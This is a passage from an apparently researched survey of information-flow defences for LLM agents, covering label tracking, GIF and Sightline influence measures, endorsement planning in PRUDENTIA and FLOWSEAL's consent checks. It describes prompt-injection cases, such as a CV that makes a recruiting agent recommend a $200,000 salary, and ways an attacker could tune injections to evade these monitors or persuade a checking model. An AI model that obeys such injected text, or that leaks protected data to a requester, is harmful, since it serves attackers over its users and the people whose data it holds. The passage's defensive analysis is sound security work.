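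Secrets can leak in a similar way. In a variant of the hotel example, a confidential list of negotiated prices replaces the web page among the four documents. Marco may read the other three, and he asks what Hotel Nord costs. If the confidential list has no special price for the hotel, the model's first answer is 140 euros. The other three documents support that answer, so the program lowers the label and Marco sees the price. If the company has negotiated a price of 110 euros, the first answer is 110. The other documents don't support it, so the label stays secret and the program refuses to reply. Marco can infer from a refusal that the company probably has a special price, and from an answer that it probably has none, even though the answer contains only information from documents he may read.

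The program chooses L′ = s(C) and then generates y′ from C|L′. Once L′ is fixed, y′ depends only on documents at or below L′. But s takes all of C as input, so L′ can depend on documents that the program then hides. As with restricted answers, the number of options limits the leak. The limit is one bit for two labels, but 14 bits for the 14 separately labelled documents in the test with personal records.

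Both methods prevent forbidden explicit flows in the regenerated output, but they leave this implicit flow through the choice of inputs, and neither paper's safety argument covers it. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the new answer depends only on documents at or below its label, even if an attacker misleads the search. That is true of the second run alone, but not of the whole procedure. Zhong and colleagues' claim that screening mistakes cannot compromise security has the same gap.

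How much this matters depends on the labels and on who can steer the choice. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", every trusted document stays in the smaller context, so an attacker can do little more than keep the label high and block an action. Labels that also track who may read the data allow the attack on Priya's note. Repeated choices, like repeated branches, can also reveal more than one bit. For example, an injected instruction could make the judge's choices depend on an account balance, so that each call narrows down the balance.

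Systems such as FIDES already tolerate implicit flows, so this is not a new kind of weakness for them. Costa and colleagues write that their framework could accommodate the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, but that they left it out for simplicity.

The strict remedy is to treat the choice of subset as a branch, following the rule in *SPA*. Because the screener reads the whole context, the regenerated answer would then get the label of the whole context, and hiding documents would have no benefit.

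A program can avoid the leak by choosing the subset without reading restricted text. For a reply to Marco, it could always use exactly the documents he may read. LIO deals with a similar leak by making the programmer set the label of a sub-computation's result in advance. Secure multi-execution, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues compare with their own, runs a program once for each security level and replaces any input above that level with a dummy value. The agent would then tell Marco that the price is 140 euros whether or not the company had negotiated a lower one. That answer might be out of date, and the agent could not warn him, because the warning would reveal that the confidential list gives a different price.

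## Reading influence from inside the model

Generating an answer again takes extra model calls, and the second answer can be worse than the first. A program can instead keep the first answer, estimate which inputs shaped it, and drop the labels of the others. Alex's lunch reply to Marco would lose Priya's label if her sales figures had no effect on it. But if the program overlooks an input that did shape the answer, the label will be too low, whereas overlooking an input when regenerating only makes the answer less useful.

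### How GIF measures sensitivity

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF (geometric information flow), a method by Štorek and colleagues, is based on what would happen if a little random noise were added to the embeddings of one passage. If the noise would change which token the model is likely to write next, that token carries information about the noise, and GIF counts this as flow from the passage.

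Let U be the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, and let Y be the next token. The flow is the mutual information

I(U; Y) = H(average next-token distribution) − average of H(next-token distribution)

where H is the entropy and both averages run over the noise. If the noise has no effect, every distribution is the same and the flow is zero.

An exact calculation would have to average the model's output over all possible noise. GIF uses an approximation that holds close to the actual prompt:

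1. The Jacobian J records how far the model's internal state moves when each number in the passage's embeddings moves slightly.
2. The output matrix W converts that movement into changes in the scores of the possible next tokens.
3. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the tokens' probabilities, measures how much those changes shift the probabilities.

These combine into M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of M, which show how visible noise is in each direction, then

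GIF score = ½ · the sum of log(1 + τλᵢ)

M is too large to compute for every token, so the program estimates the sum of M's eigenvalues by sending a few random vectors forwards and backwards through the model. In a test on a small model, even the coarsest estimate ranked input tokens in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

In one example, a recruiting agent reads a CV that contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

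### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF score + o(τ)

Any amount by which the score understates the flow shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets weaker. This bound applies only to the effect of faint noise in one passage of one fixed prompt on a single next token, and it assumes that the model responds smoothly near that prompt. Because the program estimates the score with random vectors, the bound holds for the estimate only with high probability.

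Attackers choose words rather than adding faint noise to the embeddings. Replacing "rejected" with "approved" moves the embeddings a long way, and the model may behave quite differently there. The theorem doesn't cover such a change.

### From scores to decisions

A large flow may be harmless, so GIF passes its results to a declassifier, which decides whether to allow the action. Štorek and colleagues tested two declassifiers. The first works only in experiments, because it requires the tokens that belong to the injection or the private data to be identified in advance. It blocks the action if those tokens make up too large a share of the k highest-scoring input tokens.

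The table shows how well this share separates runs that broke the policy from runs that didn't, averaged over six open models. Chance is 50%, and perfect separation is 100%. MSB tests attacks on tool-using agents, and AgentDAM tests whether web agents leak private data.

| Benchmark | GIF, k = 5 | GIF, k = 50 | RTBAS attention, k = 5 | RTBAS attention, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 75% | 91% | 56% | 84% |
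| MSB | 84% | 92% | 53% | 76% |
| AgentDAM | 64% | 75% | 54% | 57% |

The second declassifier is a language model. It receives the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three highest-scoring passages, and outputs "allow" or "deny". Its performance was 0.97 to 1.22 times that of the same model reading the whole run. With one passage, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. With three passages, the small open model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

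GIF needs access to a model's internals, but that model can be different from the one the agent runs on. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model computed the scores for runs by much larger models, the accuracy of the verdicts (F1) changed by at most 0.7 points.

GIF can also find influence that a benchmark misses. In one AgentDojo run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the address to the injection.

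These experiments measure how well a monitor detects violations, not how many harmless actions an agent could complete if GIF removed labels, so the results cannot be compared with the tasks that FIDES recovered. The practical declassifier is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could write an injection intended to make it answer "allow". A program that compares two labels doesn't have this weakness.

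### How Sightline reads attention

Sightline, Xu and colleagues' method, relies on the fact that a transformer moves information between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which read earlier positions in parallel. If a head at one position gives an earlier position attention weight a, a small change at the earlier position can change the head's output by at most a × c times the size of the change, where c depends on the model's weights and the text.

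Xu and colleagues extend this bound through all the layers, much as a taint tracker follows data through a program. If no chain of attention connects a passage to the output, small changes to the passage have no first-order effect on the output. But almost every passage gets some attention, so the bound alone rules out very few passages. A model can also attend heavily to a passage without using it, for example because one attention head cancels what another contributes.

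Sightline therefore learns which attention patterns indicate that the output used an input. For each head, it records the average attention from the output to the input, the highest attention from any output token, and the input's share of the head's attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression, trained on 4,781 labelled examples from ordinary programs, combines these into one score. Its weights can be negative, so high attention from some heads can count as evidence that the output did not use the input.

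This requires one pass through the model, which took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call in the tests. If the model is closed, an open model can process the same prompt and output instead, and in the tests this was about as accurate on average.

### Why a faint signal proves nothing

Suppose an agent asks a model whether Priya approved Marco's invoice, and the answer depends entirely on one email. Xu and colleagues use a simple model with this structure. Let u = 1 if the email confirms the approval and u = −1 if it denies it. The score for "yes" is 20u and the score for "no" is 0, so

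probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u))

When u = 1, the probability of "no" is about two in a billion, and moving u slightly has almost no effect. The gradient of the log-probability is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the sensitivity that GIF measures is 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. But changing u to −1 turns the answer from "yes" to "no", so the email determines the answer even though both signals are nearly zero.

The same happens in real models because F shrinks towards zero as one token's probability approaches 1. In about one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs, the top token had more than 99% of the probability. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF scored 63–75% at separating used from unused inputs, where 50% is again chance, and Sightline scored 91–96%.

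GIF's good results on AgentDojo don't necessarily contradict this. For a given output token, the same F applies to every passage, so confidence lowers all the scores together and probably changes their ranking little, and the declassifiers need only the ranking. A program that drops every label below a fixed threshold, however, has to compare scores between calls, and it could drop a label simply because the model was confident.

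Štorek and colleagues describe a case in which an agent rewrote private notes as a public comment and left out a home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, which they call certifying zero flow. But the score shows only that small changes to the address would not have affected the output.

Removing passages one at a time fails for a different reason. If two emails confirm Priya's approval, removing either one leaves the answer at "yes", so each seems irrelevant. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a prompt contains two or more interchangeable copies.

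Faint attention also doesn't prove that a passage had no influence. In another constructed example, a passage's content determines how much attention it receives. Its actual content gets about two billionths of a head's attention, but different content would get nearly all of it and change the output. This resembles the skipped assignment in Fenton's program. None of the 11,746 true flows examined in Qwen3-8B was this extreme. In each, at least 11 heads gave the input 1% or more of their attention, so such cases seem rare when nobody is trying to cause them.

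### A threshold with a known error rate

Since no signal can certify that an input had no influence, Sightline limits how often it misses a true flow. The developer chooses a miss rate α and calibrates the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect n groups of calls with known flows. In the main tests, a group is a repository and its copies.
2. Pick one true flow at random from each group and compute its score.
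3. Calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Drop an input's label only if its score is below the threshold.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new flow from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. This technique, conformal prediction, works with any scoring method, although a poor method will remove fewer labels. With fewer than 99 groups, k is zero and Sightline keeps every label.

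At α = 1%, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unwarranted labels on single calls, depending on the model. The next-best method on each model removed 22–38%, and GIF removed 1–12%. GIF removed so few because it scores many true flows near zero when the output is confident. Keeping the labels on those flows requires a threshold below their scores, and few unused inputs score that low.

The miss rate is an average, and it can be higher for some outputs: when Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline to miss 5% of all true flows, it missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth of outputs. Developers can set a separate threshold for each level of confidence. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate below 1% at every level in the main tests, and Sightline still removed 43–61% of the unwarranted labels.

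### Sightline on an agent under attack

In the test on 120 AgentDojo tool calls mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues used a Qwen3-8B agent and set α to 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unwarranted labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. (These labels are "label creep" in the paper's terms, but over-tainting in the sense used here.) AttnTrace, another attention-based method, came closest with 38.3%, but the researchers do not claim the gap is statistically significant. The other six methods removed at most 15.7%.

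The researchers then applied a policy that blocks consequential calls with any untrusted label. With Sightline's labels, the policy stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. It also stopped all 34 when only the injected tool results counted as untrusted, which is a harder test because no other untrusted input can trigger the block. But with only 34 calls, a true failure rate of up to about 8% would still be consistent with no failures, assuming the calls were independent.

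A single remaining untrusted label still blocks a harmless call, so removing half of the unwarranted labels may not unblock half of the calls. Xu and colleagues don't report how many legitimate calls their method unblocked or how many more tasks the agent could complete.

Mistakes can also build up over a long run. Later calls usually read earlier results, so if one call wrongly drops a label from its result, the label may also be missing from everything derived from that result. If a label has to survive ten calls and each has an independent 5% chance of losing it, the label will reach the end only about 60% of the time.

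### Tracing meaning through recorded runs

NeuroTaint, the tool presented in *Ghost in the Agent*, needs no access to the model's internals. It examines the log after a run, so it can explain a harmful action but not prevent it. For each consequential action, it works in three stages:

1. It builds a graph that links sources to later steps. It saves these links with anything the agent stores, so they remain available in later sessions.
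2. It searches the action's arguments for content from each linked source. It looks for a random marker that it attached to the source, overlapping text, and similar meaning in the whole source or a part of it.
3. If it finds nothing, it uses the replacement test described earlier, in which a language model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

NeuroTaint's third stage can detect that a web page changed the agent's choice of tool, even if the page contributed no text. But it replaces one source at a time, so two sources with the same message can hide each other's influence.

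TaintBench contains 400 scenarios, half of which are designed to include a flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely shared a topic with the source, but only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. The second result may make the detector look more accurate than it is. The paper's usual threshold for similar meaning is 0.60, but "safe-control policies" use 0.95. If that means the harmless scenarios had their own threshold, the detector's settings depended partly on the right answer.

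FIDES did much worse in the same test. It reportedly flagged 94 of 140 ordinary scenarios without a flow and missed 23 of 40 implicit flows. The misses are hard to reconcile with FIDES's published design. In the paper's example, an agent reads a poisoned search result and then sends data to the attacker's website instead of running code. A FIDES planner that had read the result would have an untrusted context, so it would label the call untrusted. If the result were in a hidden variable, the planner would never read the instruction in it.

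*Ghost in the Agent* describes FIDES as a check for a path from a source tool to a consequential one, but does not explain how the researchers implemented it. Their version flagged nothing in any scenario on four of the 20 agent frameworks. The figures therefore probably come from a simplified path detector, which makes them weak evidence of how often the real FIDES over-taints or misses a flow.

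### Labels that record an amount

Ordinary labels record whether data may have influenced an output, but not how much. GIF builds on quantitative information flow, an older field that measures the amount. Štorek and colleagues describe a natural policy that refuses an action when the estimated flow exceeds a threshold. A graded label would attach that estimate to the data. A policy could then accept a calendar reminder with a little untrusted influence but refuse a payment with any untrusted influence.

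The difficulty is combining the amounts. A join that keeps the larger of two amounts would let many small leaks through. Adding the amounts is safer, but the total can only grow, as with a budget for yes/no answers.

GIF's bits are also a poor unit for such a policy because they depend on the chosen noise level τ and don't measure how many bits of a secret an observer could recover. Štorek and colleagues compared rankings because scores from different methods have no common scale, and they did not test a fixed limit in bits. The labels in *Ghost in the Agent* include a number from 0 to 1, but it expresses confidence that a flow occurred, not the size of the flow. In the third stage, this number is the judging model's self-reported confidence.

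Graded labels would suit long secrets better than untrusted data, because a single false bit can still release a payment.

### When the attacker chooses the input

Sightline's miss rate holds only if new calls resemble the calibration calls. The new group must be exchangeable with the calibration groups, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them. This assumption is plausible for ordinary programs. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on one collection of repositories and tested it on another, it still missed about 1% of true flows.

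An attacker can break this assumption by choosing the input after the threshold is fixed. The models in the tests are open, and Xu and colleagues plan to publish the trained scoring rules, so an attacker could try many versions of an injection in private and send one that the agent obeys but Sightline scores as unused. If Sightline misses 1% of working versions, an attacker who tries 100 independent ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that escapes detection.

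The AgentDojo result doesn't settle the matter, because Sightline's threshold came from other runs in the same set of attacks. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Štorek and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade their own method, so the difficulty of evasion is unclear. The attack text would have to control the model while producing the attention pattern of unused text. A score below the learned threshold would be enough, so the text would not have to reduce the attention to almost nothing.

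Some other methods have more obvious weaknesses. An attacker can defeat methods that remove one passage at a time by sending the same false claim in two emails. A fixed threshold on GIF scores would be vulnerable to an instruction so clear that the model follows it with near certainty.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that a related defence, detecting instructions hidden in data, has failed against attackers who adapt to the detectors. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Sightline measures influence instead of looking for malicious text, so it need not fail in the same way, but it too relies on patterns learned from examples. Adding evasive attacks to the calibration data would help against similar attacks, though the attacker could then search for a new kind.

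The risk of dropping a label depends on who wrote the labeled data. An untrusted email may come from an attacker with a reason to hide its influence, so a statistical estimate is weak grounds for releasing a payment. Priya, by contrast, did not write her sales figures to deceive Sightline. If the whole context is trusted, a small miss rate may be acceptable for confidentiality labels. Removing those labels could help with calendar invitations, which must satisfy the permitted-flow rule even in a trusted context. But once the agent reads a stranger's email, that email could contain instructions to encode the figures in an innocent-looking sentence, and the calibration would no longer describe how the secret reaches the output.

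## Asking a person to release a label, and planning to avoid it

Better tracking cannot help when a label is correct but the flow it blocks is harmless. Someone then has to lower the label or allow that particular action. The two options differ in how often they interrupt the user and how much the user permits with each approval.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues compare approving individual tool calls with endorsing the data, using a benign email that contains a ten-item to-do list. Suppose each item needs a tool call that must satisfy the trusted-action rule. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email when opening it. If the user agrees, the program relabels the email as trusted, the context stays trusted, and all ten calls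 go ahead without another request.

Endorsing a text can replace several approvals, but it is riskier because the user sees only the text, not the specific actions the agent will later take because of it. If the email also contains an instruction that the user overlooked, such as to forward the mailbox to a stranger, that instruction now counts as trusted too. The usual policy for messages adds to the risk because it lets the agent send a message to anyone as long as the context is trusted. Endorsing one email therefore also removes the check on who may read what the agent sends.

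*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, describes what happens when a user carelessly confirms a poisoned summary. From then on, the agent can read the summary, which may mislead its reasoning, and copy its text into calls to data tools without asking again. Especially sensitive tools still require text that the user typed or endorsed for that tool. An optional setting applies the same rule to data tools, so the agent must ask again before sending them text that the user endorsed for another purpose. Even with this setting on, the summary can still mislead the agent's reasoning.

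### How PRUDENTIA plans

The FIDES planner has no information about the policies, so it may open a hidden variable for convenience even when its next call needs a trusted context. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planner the goal of interrupting the user as little as possible, in addition to completing the task. It changes the planner's instructions and tools but not the program that checks the calls, so a bad plan should cause extra requests to the user rather than forbidden actions.

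Each tool's description includes the tool's policy, so the planner can identify in advance which calls will need a trusted context. The planner also tracks whether its own context is still trusted.

Before the planner opens a variable, a new planning tool requires it to write down why it needs the text, why a query to the quarantined model would not be enough, what it expects to find, and which restricted calls will follow. The tool returns only an acknowledgement, so any benefit comes from making the planner reason through the decision.

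If the planner does need to read the variable, it chooses between endorsement and taint by counting the restricted calls that it still has to make:

| Restricted calls after opening | Requests with endorsement | Requests without endorsement | Instruction to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | open without endorsement |
| One | 1 | 1 | open without endorsement |
| k, where k is at least 2 | 1 | k | ask for endorsement |

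When the numbers are equal, the planner accepts the taint and the user approves the single call. This is also safer because the user sees the actual action. The planner is supposed to make restricted calls before it opens anything without endorsement. For example, if Alex wants an invoice paid and a newsletter summarised, the agent should pay the invoice first.

In one published run, the user asks about the day's appointments and requests a password reset link from an email. Neither request needs a restricted call, so the planner opens the appointment descriptions without asking for endorsement. It does the same with the email after a query to the quarantined model fails. It then answers without having interrupted the user, whereas an agent that always asked for endorsement would have done so needlessly.

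When PRUDENTIA opens one variable without endorsement, it opens all of them, on the reasoning that hiding the others no longer helps once the context is untrusted. That is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. Suppose Alex's agent holds one email that Nadia may read and another that she may not. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent can still write to Nadia if it opens only the first email, but not if it opens both. AgentDojo's policies include few confidentiality requirements, so this restriction would hardly affect the benchmark results.

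### Results on AgentDojo

The table compares FIDES with PRUDENTIA. Each cell gives the FIDES value first, and an endorsement counts as one request, like an approval.

| Model | Completed with no requests (%) | Completed with unlimited requests (%) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 → 42.5 | 56.3 → 61.4 | 7.8 → 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1 → 59.1 | 64.3 → 69.8 | 18.8 → 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2 → 59.4 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 36.8 → 19.2 |
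| GPT-5 | 57.1 → 72.7 | 78.9 → 80.0 | 41.3 → 7.3 |

On o3-mini, PRUDENTIA's unattended task completion rate was 9 percentage points higher. On o4-mini, it roughly halved the approval load. Its completion rate fell by 2.5 points, but that drop is well within the variation between runs.

The largest gain was on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks unattended, about the same as the unprotected planner with a person approving everything (72.3%). PRUDENTIA made about one request for every eleven completed tasks, while FIDES made about one for every two.

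On GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks unattended than FIDES and placed three times as much load on the person supervising it. The method depends on the model's ability to predict the consequences of its plan, and current models are probably better at this than any in the table.

With GPT-5 and FIDES, about 15 of the 97 tasks needed exactly one request. Only about six needed more, but those six accounted for some 26 of the 41 requests. With PRUDENTIA, about seven tasks needed one request and hardly any needed more. One would expect this pattern if endorsement replaces repeated approvals within a task and better planning removes many single approvals.

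Kolluri and colleagues' breakdown by task type supports the same conclusion. On data-independent tasks, where opening a variable is unnecessary, PRUDENTIA completed up to 25% more tasks unattended than FIDES. On data-dependent tasks, it reduced the load on the user by a factor of up to 2.5. But they compared whole agents, so neither figure isolates the effect of one part of the design.

This planning takes more computation. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 US cents, compared with 1.5 for FIDES. With o4-mini, the number of turns per banking task rose from 3.4 to 7.9. To reduce this overhead, Kolluri and colleagues suggest training models to plan this way instead of relying on long instructions.

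### Why the load on WASP was zero

PRUDENTIA is the version of FIDES that needed no approvals on WASP with any of the four models tested. No attack succeeded against it, whereas attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

The benchmark suits this design unusually well because the site's own buttons and text boxes count as trusted, so the agent can click and type while everything other users wrote stays hidden. With o3-mini, it completed 58.3% of the Reddit cases, up from 25.0% for the basic agent, and 72.9% of the GitLab cases, the same as the basic agent. Commenting and upvoting never require the agent to open a variable, so these results don't test endorsement.

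### The people in these tests never make mistakes

No real person answered the requests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would grant every harmless request, whether for an endorsement or an approval, and stop every harmful call.

Endorsement makes the second assumption harder to believe. To endorse an email safely, a user has to read all of it and notice anything a model might take as an instruction, while approving a payment safely only requires checking an amount and an account. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study missed a plainly dangerous command in a single prompt, and a sentence buried in a long email is probably easier to miss. Fewer requests may leave people more alert, but each mistake affects more actions. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the requests to future work.

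### Endorsement without a person

Some values need no human judgement because the agent can check them against something it already trusts. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, an agent that works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its planner sees only the trusted parts of the screen, and a quarantined model reads the rest.

In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. Asking a second model whether this is the right package would be unsafe, because the supposed name could be a sentence that argues for its own acceptance. SA-CUA separates the expectation from the candidate:

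1. A component that has not seen the candidate works out what the answer should be, using only trusted sources, such as the planner model's own knowledge or the user's list of contacts.
2. An ordinary program compares the candidate with this expectation and relabels it as trusted only if they match.

An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot pass off a value that the agent did not expect. If the expectation is a set of values or a pattern, the attacker can still choose among the values that fit. The method also needs a trusted source that contains the answer, so it could confirm Nadia's address but not the account number of a supplier that Alex has never paid before.

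With the model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks on one benchmark, and no attack succeeded. CaMeL-CUA, an adaptation of CaMeL for computer use, completed 18.5%. Much of that gap may be because CaMeL-CUA's planner has no access to the screen.

A fixed rule can be even simpler. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a quarantined model sorts an email into a category, which the agent uses as the subject of its reply. The program maps the model's output to one of a few known tags before endorsing it, so the sender can influence only which tag appears.

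### Why secrets need a different decision

PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse data but not declassify it. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which the user can take into account when approving a single call.

Suppose Alex is happy for the agent to tell Nadia the total of the sales figures in Priya's email. If Alex relabelled the whole email so that Nadia could read it, the agent could also send her every detail in any later message. Approving one message releases only the text in that message. Endorsement differs because trust comes in degrees. Alex might trust a to-do list enough to let the agent create calendar entries from it, but not make payments.

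Alex's approval would release Priya's figures without her consent. Under Myers and Liskov's decentralized labels, only Priya could relax her own policy.

### FLOWSEAL: the owner and a checking model

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe FLOWSEAL, which sends such requests to the person the data is about. They were concerned with people who talk an agent into revealing something, without any injected command. In their running example, Jane's agent knows the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants to find it out. She has three ways of asking:

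- She shares a document and invites the agent to fill in its section.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves standing are the true ones, which is an implicit flow.
- She puts the instruction to write down the details on a shared page, and asks by email only for the reply "completed".

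An agent with instructions to seek consent before sharing information may not recognise any of these as a request for information. FLOWSEAL therefore puts the check in a program between the agent and its tools:

1. The program keeps a register of protected records, each with its owner and permitted recipients.
2. When the agent tries to write or share something, the program identifies the recipient. It allows anything to recipients whom the owner trusts and nothing to those on a blocklist.
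3. For other recipients, it gives a separate model the protected records and the proposed text, but none of the conversation. The model answers "safe" only if nothing in the text derives from the records.
4. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can rewrite the text or request access. The request goes to the owner, whose consent lets that recipient have those records.

All the records count as tainted from the start, so nearly every message to an unlisted recipient goes to the checking model. Label creep is in effect complete before the agent does anything, and the model undoes it one message at a time. In a test without the model, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks when the program blocked all such messages, because the owners in that test ignored requests for access. When the program let all the messages through, 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked in the shared-document attack.

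### What FLOWSEAL prevented and what it blocked

Few items leaked with the checking model in place. This table compares the checking model with a prompt that tells the agent to verify identities and wait for the owner's consent.

| Attack | Items leaked with the consent prompt (%) | Items leaked with FLOWSEAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared document | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6 | 2.3 |
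| Splitting the request between channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL and 44.7% with the consent prompt. With a simpler prompt, it completed 75.9% but leaked 13% to 55% of the items in the three attacks. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate in the deletion attack was 34.7% with another defence and zero with FLOWSEAL, although this test counted only facts leaked word for word.

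FLOWSEAL did badly in a further test where the recipient had a legitimate request and the owner would consent if the agent asked. The agent disclosed only 32.7% of the records under FLOWSEAL, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, but it made 0.71 requests per run, compared with roughly one under the others, and that difference seems too small to explain the whole shortfall. FLOWSEAL removes much of the over-restriction on harmless messages but leaves a good deal of it on justified disclosures.

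Their theorem guarantees that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly outputs "safe". The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy, but the model sometimes misses a paraphrase, and in one run the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered. Shim and colleagues also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

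They exclude prompt injection from their threat model, partly because recent models resist it better. An agent that reads strangers' emails can't rely on that exclusion. An attacker could use an injection to tell the agent to encode the diagnosis, or to add a sentence to the message meant to persuade the checking model.

### FIDES does not leave enforcement to the model

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the program around the language model checks every call against the policy. Microsoft's prototypes work the same way, and Microsoft describes the policy engine as independent of the model's judgement. Persuading the model that a disclosure is routine doesn't change any label. Shim and colleagues claim that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which would make it vulnerable to their attacks, but the published algorithm contradicts this.

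Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES, so their results don't show how it would fare. The outcome would depend on the policy. If the planner had read both Emily's page and Mark's record, its context would be untrusted and Emily would not be a permitted reader, so both rules would block the disclosure. If the planner instead left both texts hidden, had the quarantined model fill in Emily's form, and posted the result unread, the policy in the AgentDojo experiments would allow the post because it ignored the arguments, but a policy that always required recipients to be permitted readers would block it.

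### Who may release a label

One way to compare the arrangements is by robust declassification, the principle that an attacker who interferes should learn no more than one who only watches. Seip and colleagues apply the corresponding test for endorsement, which is that a value must not influence the check that determines whether it is trusted.

| Who decides | Example | How an attacker could bring about a release |
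|---|---|---|
| The user | PRUDENTIA | hide an instruction in a text that the user endorses |
| The data's owner | FLOWSEAL's access requests | give the agent a false reason for needing the data |
| A fixed rule | SA-CUA's comparison | choose among the values that the rule accepts |
| A model | FLOWSEAL's checking model, GIF's declassifier | write text that misleads the model |

Only the fixed rule can pass the test by design, and it passes fully only when it accepts a single value. It is also the least flexible option, because someone has to foresee the question.

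A model that reads the attacker's text fails the test. FLOWSEAL's checking model is better protected than one that reads the whole conversation, because it doesn't read Emily's arguments directly. But it still reads any of her words that the agent copies into the message.

A user who endorses an email by reading it is in much the same position as the model. The user can do better by relying on something outside the email, such as remembering that Priya promised to send a list that morning. In PRUDENTIA, the planner asks for endorsement while its context is still trusted, so an outsider can influence what the email contains but generally not which email the agent submits. One mistaken endorsement removes this protection, because the planner then reads the attacker's instructions in a context that still counts as trusted.

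The owner of a secret is the right person to decide whether to release it, but may know little about the request. In FLOWSEAL, the agent states the purpose of the disclosure, which it may have learned from the person who wants the data. If Emily tells the agent that a doctor urgently needs the diagnosis, the owner, Mark, may see her claim as the agent's own explanation. His consent also covers more than one message, because it lets Emily get the same records again later. An owner could judge the request better if it showed the exact text, the recipient and the source of the stated reason. Consent could also expire once the agent has sent that text, so that it covers only one message.

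## Splitting the work among agents and sessions

An agent needs fewer releases if restricted data never enters the context in which it acts. It can have a sub-agent read the data, in a second model conversation with its own context label. The sub-agent's context becomes tainted, but the caller's context stays clean until the caller reads the answer. This works like toLabeled in LIO, except that a language model performs the isolated computation.

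Let ℓ be the caller's context label. The sub-agent starts with label ℓ because the caller wrote its instructions. If the sub-agent reads data with label m, its label and the label of its answer rise to ℓ ⊔ m. The caller's label rises to ℓ ⊔ m only if the caller reads the answer.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to save a comparison of delivery dates from three suppliers' websites and then pay Marco's invoice. Alex gives the amount and the account. If the agent reads the websites in the same conversation, they taint the payment. If a sub-agent reads them and returns the comparison sealed, the caller can save it without reading it and still make the payment. But if Alex wants to order from whichever supplier delivers soonest, the caller has to read the answer. Its context is then as untrusted as if it had visited the websites itself, unless the policy makes an exception for restricted answers.

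### Splitting before the read

The agent has to open the second context before the data arrives, because its own label won't fall afterwards. Before each tool call, *APPA* therefore computes the label the context would have after it. If the agent would lose permissions, it must either explicitly accept the loss or run the call in a disposable branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and the original conversation stays unchanged.

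Each branch has its own labels, but all branches share one record of completed actions. A rule against paying the same invoice twice therefore still works if the agent opens a new branch. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as sent emails. *APPA* reports that agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded test runs. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the branches contributed.

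An agent can sometimes avoid a block by reordering its steps. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) permits an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. Suppose Alex asks for a change to the budget, described in a document by Priya, and a change to the staffing plan, described in a document by Marco. Alex has permission to make both changes, but Priya can change only the budget and Marco only the staffing plan. If the agent reads both documents first, it can't make either change. If it reads Priya's document and changes the budget before opening Marco's, the budget change goes through.

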